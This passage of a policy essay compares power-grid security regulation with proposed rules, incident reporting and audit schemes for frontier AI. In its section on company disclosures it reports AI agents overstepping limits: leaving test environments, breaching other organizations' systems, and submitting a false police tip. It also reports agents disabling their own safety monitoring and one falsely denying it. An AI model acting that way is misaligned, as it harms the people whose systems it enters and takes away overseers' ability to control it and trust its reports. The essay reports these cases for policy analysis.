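These interventions were quicker and stronger than anything in the state laws, but they gave companies little idea of what would satisfy the government. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models, but more than three months later the administration had not published it. A group of advocacy organizations asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The standards utilities must meet, by contrast, are public.

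Several bills would create permanent federal rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a testing program at the Department of Energy before release. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators of models would not need a license, and the draft would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report, *Anthropic to revise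 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The standard for blocking a model is probably the most important part. If a government had to prove imminent catastrophe, it would need strong evidence about a new model in the days or weeks before release, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. But a court would protect companies against an order as sudden and unexplained as the one that stopped Fable 5. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

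### What companies have disclosed about incidents

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving AI models in 2026 comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most from May or June, according to Fortune's October 2026 report, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, as Mascellino describes. Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

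The companies were often slow to tell the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's November 2026 article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

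In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm. Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable" (Fortune, October 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers other actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of those cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

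On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Reporting deadlines now exist, but they would not necessarily have covered these incidents:

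| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| White House Accord | None |
| Grid security rules, for comparison | 1 hour if the incident affects the grid |

California's definition of a reportable incident mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophe. A false tip that a website filtered out would not qualify, and the Medicare breach probably wouldn't either. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which resembles the October 20 cases, but only if the behavior materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The report also goes to a California agency, not to the victim, so Australia could have waited until September to hear of the breach even if OpenAI had reported it within 15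 days.

As with utilities' self-reports, OpenAI's 19 cases are not evidence that its models behave worse than those of a company that has published none. But AI companies have no equivalent of NERC's auditors to look for unreported cases, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the 19 are nearly all the cases or a small fraction.

The AI companies have been more open than the power sector in naming themselves and describing what went wrong. NERC has kept its security cases confidential since 2020. The AI companies' disclosures are voluntary, though, so a company could stop them if the publicity became too damaging.

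### FERC's order on data centers

Frontier AI has one direct connection to the grid's mandatory rules. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to file binding reliability standards for data centers and other large computing loads (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The order concerns how these sites draw electricity.

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. Data centers protect their computers by switching to batteries or generators when the voltage dips, and if many switch at once, a large part of the demand disappears. In northern Virginia in July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center load, roughly the output of a large power station, dropped off the grid within seconds. The frequency and voltage rose. Operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power station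 but not of so much demand, and they had to reduce generation to bring the frequency and voltage back down.

A reliability standard could require a data center to stay connected through short voltage dips, or to tell the grid operator in advance how its equipment will react. Google, Meta and SpaceX run their own large data centers, so some of the Accord's signatories could become registered entities once NERC can register the companies behind these loads. A developer that rents all its computing might never be registered.

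The standards will not cover the models that run in these data centers. An owner could face a federal fine if its data center dropped off the grid during a voltage dip, but it would not have violated any NERC standard if a model inside broke into a government website, even if the company had promised in the Accord to prevent that. The CIP standards would not apply either, because they protect computers that the grid depends on, not model weights.

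## What the utility record predicts for frontier AI rules

The grid has had binding security rules since 2008, while the first binding rules for frontier AI began to apply in August 2025. Utilities therefore provide a much longer record of how companies respond to promises, rules and inspections. Six patterns in that record suggest how AI developers will behave, and events over the next few years could confirm or refute each one. Differences between utilities and AI developers strengthen some of these predictions and weaken others.

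### Expensive promises

Frontier AI companies will probably keep voluntary promises that take little money or staff and weaken those that take a lot. After the Aurora warning, most of the utilities that FERC interviewed took only some of the recommended steps. A pipeline operator that adopted most of TSA's guidelines skipped the vulnerability assessments because it lacked staff.

Nobody can fine an AI developer for breaking a purely voluntary promise, just as nobody could fine those companies for stopping partway. Some promises are also a much greater burden than others. Writing a report takes a few weeks of staff time, strict protection of model weights slows researchers down every day, and holding back a finished model could mean losing months of sales. The evidence so far is consistent with developers keeping the more burdensome promises less well. Wang and colleagues found that companies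 did worst on weight security, and four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause.

The White House Accord can test the prediction, unlike that evidence, which is older than the prediction. If the prediction is right, all six signatories will hire an auditor by December 31, because it costs them little, and any backsliding will begin when a safety control would delay a release. The prediction would fail if a signatory kept its promise by holding back a finished model for months while a competitor sold a comparable one.

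AI companies' promises may carry more weight than the utilities' did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American tort law treats voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice, particularly when a company has publicly committed to them. Someone harmed by a model could therefore cite a broken promise in a lawsuit. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety programs in aviation and nuclear power, and expects such programs to be useful. But a strict regulator backed the nuclear operators' voluntary efforts.

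### Controls that a rule can describe

Binding rules should raise the weakest companies' performance on protections that a rule can describe and an inspector can check. The CIP standards require companies to change default passwords at medium-impact sites, while EPA's inspectors found default passwords at water systems, which had no such duty. The 2018 water law required only documents. Nearly all covered systems certified that they had written them, but many of the documents were inadequate.

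Much of the work of protecting model weights is ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can copy the files and recording each access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that conventional security audits are mature and that some leading developers already use them. An inspector could check these measures at an AI company much as an auditor does at a utility control center, but no comparable test can establish that a model will never deceive its users.

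Under the EU's rules, weight security should therefore improve faster than the control of misbehaving models. Most companies in Wang's study scored zero on weight security, so repeating the same questions in 2028 would be a fair test. Higher scores alone would not be enough to credit the rules, because companies might have improved without them.

California's law will probably get nearly every covered company to produce a framework, but it will probably do less to make those frameworks strong, because each company writes its own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes holding every covered developer's framework to minimum federal standards, which would bring the law closer to the grid's rules.

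### Companies that decide whether a rule applies

When a company judges whether it crosses a threshold, it will tend to conclude that it doesn't. Most owners of power plants named no critical assets in 2009, operators of many high-risk pipelines named no critical facilities, and FERC staff keep finding control centers rated too low. Some of these companies made honest mistakes, but a high rating brought extra work, so they had little reason to check whether their ratings were too low.

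AI laws often use the computing power spent on training as a threshold. Suppose a rule counted only pre-training, the first stage. A developer might spend 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward:

8 × 10²⁵ + 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

The total is above a threshold of 10²⁶, but the rule would not cover the model because only the first figure counts. Counting all training would close this gap, but a developer can still get better answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, and no training total includes that computing. Brundage and colleagues say that both reinforcement learning and this "test-time" computing have grown in importance.

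The largest developers can't plausibly claim that AI laws don't apply to them. Disputes are more likely to be about whether a particular model has reached a danger level in the company's own framework, as in the argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Independent evaluators could retest a sample of the models that developers had rated below that level. If the evaluators agreed with nearly all the ratings, AI developers would be doing better than utilities did.

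### Slow rules and sudden orders

Detailed rules will lag behind the technology, and governments will issue abrupt orders in the meantime. FERC approved the first CIP standards in January 2008, but full compliance was not mandatory until 2010, according to FERC testimony to the Senate Energy Committee. The first compliance deadline for CIP-015 falls more than five years after FERC ordered the standard.

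Data center rules are a current example. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after data centers suddenly dropped off the grid in Virginia. FERC has told NERC to file standards by the end of 2026 and a work plan for a second phase by March 2027, according to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026). *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) projects that adoption of such standards will continue past late 2027.

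AI models change much faster than substations. OpenAI released both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 in the first seven months of 2026. More than half of the time for CIP-015 was for buying and installing equipment, whereas an AI developer could make many software changes in weeks. But drafting and approval alone took more than two years, long enough for several generations of models.

Governments can move faster by skipping consultation. TSA issued its first pipeline directive within weeks of the Colonial attack, but it had to rewrite its July 2021 directive a year later. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 within days and later reversed the decision. The prediction would be wrong if a regulator wrote a detailed requirement for a new AI risk within a year of identifying it and did not soon have to withdraw or rewrite the requirement.

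### Penalties and reporting

Fines can discourage companies from reporting their own failures, but the grid's rules have partly avoided this. In interviews with Sahin and colleagues, some practitioners said that utilities hold back incident reports, yet companies themselves find most of the recorded noncompliances. In the western grid, self-reports under the security standards have risen 50% in four years, according to WECC.

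WECC says that stronger internal controls and new versions of the standards affect reporting, so the rise in reporting doesn't prove that companies have become more candid. Still, regular audits and lenient treatment of minor lapses give grid companies good reasons to report.

California can fine developers, but it has no auditors looking for unreported incidents, so its law gives developers few reasons to report. Developers will probably report what the law clearly covers and publish fewer minor cases of the kind they disclosed voluntarily in 2026. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who study the nuclear industry as a model for AI have examined its incident reporting systems for ways to learn from accidents and near misses.

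The share of known incidents that victims or outside researchers discover first is a better measure than the number of reports, which depends on how many incidents happen and how many the companies notice. The prediction will have failed if that share stays low and companies keep publishing minor cases after New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

### Outside checks

Outside checks on compliance should matter more than whether the rules are mandatory. The water law is mandatory, but utilities certify their own compliance, and the survey of defense contractors showed how far such claims can exceed verified results.

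Outside certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents among Responsible Care's members. But the program's codes set no emission levels, and no government agency could fine a member for falling short of the codes. An outside check probably needs a specific standard and someone with the power to act on the result.

California and New York don't require audits, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models. The AI Office should therefore uncover more broken commitments than the state authorities over the next few years. If state officials uncovered just as many through whistleblowers and journalists, inspections would matter less for AI than they have for utilities.

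### Where the comparison fails

Frontier developers are few and rich, which makes outside checking much easier than it would be for 49,500 community water systems. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026), a lawyer, uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring an AI engineer. At that rate, a staff of 200 would cost $200 million, or about $33 million each if six companies shared the cost. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Frontier developers therefore can't reasonably argue, as small towns can, that money must come before rules. But fines of the size that utilities pay would mean almost nothing to such rich companies, and each has more influence over the rules than a typical utility does.

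The lack of agreed controls weakens the case for detailed technical rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment." They recommend process certification and continuous monitoring instead of a single test of one model. The pipeline rules took a similar course after 2022. In both cases a good process does not guarantee a good result, and an AI company with a good process can still release a dangerous model. The lack of agreed controls is much less of a problem for weight security, where many of the necessary controls are well known.

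Occasional audits are less useful when systems change quickly. A three-year gap between audits may be tolerable at a substation whose equipment lasts for decades. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit could become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose automatic monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

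Competition makes voluntary promises less reliable. A utility usually has no rival in its territory, and state regulators may let it recover its security costs from customers. An AI developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival, and no regulator guarantees that it will recover the cost. Macey and colleagues doubt that self-regulation still suits even the grid, which now depends on new energy sources as well as the large companies that once ran almost all of it.

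A binding rule for all frontier AI developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, because rivals would have to take the same precautions. The CIP standards had less of this effect, since most utilities didn't compete for customers. But a national rule would not slow developers in other countries. Competition therefore strengthens the case for binding rules but also increases the pressure to weaken them.

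### An industry body under government oversight

Several proposals for AI copy the electric grid's system, in which an industry body writes and enforces the rules and a government agency supervises it. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, by Christopher Covino, made an early case for this and called the arrangement between NERC and FERC a good model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could grow into such a body, as the council that utilities founded in 1968 became NERC. Every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the forum in April 2026, according to Lawfare.

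The idea spread quickly in the summer of 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modeled partly on NERC. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

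OpenAI preferred to give the government more of the work. Its June blueprint would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

Thomas contrasts FERC, which can't write a standard itself if NERC's response is inadequate, with the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules. Thomas would give the AI standards body a deadline and let its supervisor write the rule if the body failed. The same arrangement would have shortened the grid's disputes over loopholes in the early CIP standards.

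Congress considered something similar for the grid in 2009. A staff draft discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing would have let FERC issue cybersecurity rules that stayed in force until the "extremely cumbersome NERC process" produced acceptable replacements, but FERC never got that power.

### Licensed private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, under public supervision, have access to confidential information, check developers' claims and examine whole companies as well as individual models. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only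 at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

Another design would make certification optional. The government would license private certifiers, and a developer that passed would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This would give developers a reason to join, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. If the certifiers were lax, losing the right to sue would seriously harm victims.

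The proposals differ most in who checks compliance and who pays:

| | Grid | Google | Thomas | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | NERC's regional bodies | Private auditors that developers hire | The industry body's own examiners | Accredited private auditors |
| Who pays | Industry, through NERC | Industry; developers pay their auditors | Computing providers, through a levy | Undecided; the authors call for research |
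| Who gets the results | NERC and FERC; security cases are confidential | The industry body, confidentially | Not specified | Public summaries; full reports for boards and some regulators |

Computing providers would pass Thomas's levy on to their customers, much as utilities recover security costs through their rates. The levy would spread the cost across the industry, so a careful developer would not bear it alone.

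Legislation has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, had left House committees by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor. In the same week, ARI (2026) and other organizations urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to have the government, not companies, set the standards.

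### Capture, slowness and scarce expertise

Critics worry that the companies would control an industry body. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, based on financial regulation, that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's plan also lets the company help decide which harms deserve special rules.

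The grid's history supports part of this criticism. The industry's first CIP standards had loopholes that took years to remove. But the standards became stricter, and utilities had no binding security rules before them. To address the criticism, Thomas proposes giving independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and letting the supervisor act when the body doesn't.

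A government agency that supervises an industry's self-regulation may gradually take over. The Cato Institute describes how Congress expanded the SEC's authority over the securities industry's own regulators in 1975, after gaps in their performance became clear. People who want strong public oversight might welcome that outcome, but AI developers should not count on lasting self-rule.

Supporters also say that an industry body would be faster than a government agency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues this, while acknowledging the criticism that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable. But NERC is an industry body, and its standards take years. Much of its drafting depends on volunteers and industry ballots. Thomas's version could be quicker because paid technical staff would draft the rules and a board would approve them. It would also be new, whereas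 the grid's system has been developing since 1968.

Government expertise is a harder problem. A supervisor needs it to recognize a weak draft. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. But Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a government can build a capable team if it pays for one. A government that doesn't can end up with a team like TSA's pipeline branch, which had one employee in 2014.

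An industry body for AI would also face a legal problem that NERC largely avoids. Competing developers that agreed to delay their products could violate antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls the central legal limit on private AI governance. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety.

### The Accord's outside auditors

The six signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire auditors before any industry body or licensing system exists to supervise them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that careless firms could undercut careful ones. Both authors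 work for firms that sell audits and so have an interest in stricter rules, but a similar concern led Responsible Care's critics to ask for independent checks.

None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists covers publishing the results. If the companies publish nothing, outsiders won't be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, as with NERC's confidential security cases since 2020. The grid at least has regulators who see those cases. But publishing every detail immediately would help attackers and give companies a reason to keep audits narrow.

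NERC's older practice of publishing redacted notices of penalty is a reasonable compromise. An auditor of an AI company could publish a similar summary after the company fixed the problems, including the scope of the audit and how long each weakness had lasted.

Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor. If an audit firm earned $8 million of its $20 million annual income from one developer, a harsh report could put 40% of that income at risk. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud its auditors failed to stop, as a warning about firms that depend on a few large clients. Utilities pay for NERC too, but a utility can't replace its regional body with a more lenient one. The utility record suggests that the Accord's arrangement will lead to generous reports and narrow audits. Funding audits through a levy and having an independent body assign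 the auditors would reduce that risk, provided developers also had to give the auditors access to their systems.

The response to a bad finding matters most. According to Desai, the Accord leaves the company's internal team to address the risk and a board committee to oversee that work. Companies will probably fix problems that are easy to fix and contest findings that would delay a release. Google's proposal would let a company correct problems before the auditor finishes the report. That encourages repairs, but the final report might omit that a weakness had lasted a year. NERC's repair statistics have a similar flaw because they measure repair time from when a company reports the failure.

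The grid's record would support more optimism if findings went to an agency that could order repairs. The reforms in Duke Energy's 2019 settlement probably cost it much more than the fine. An order to fix a problem before releasing a model would also matter far more to a rich AI developer than a fine of that size.

Under the Accord's current terms, the most likely result by the end of 2027 is that all six companies will have auditors, few will have published a serious criticism, and none will have delayed a major release because of one. If a critical public report led a signatory to postpone a model, that would be strong evidence that predictions based on the utility record are too pessimistic about AI companies.
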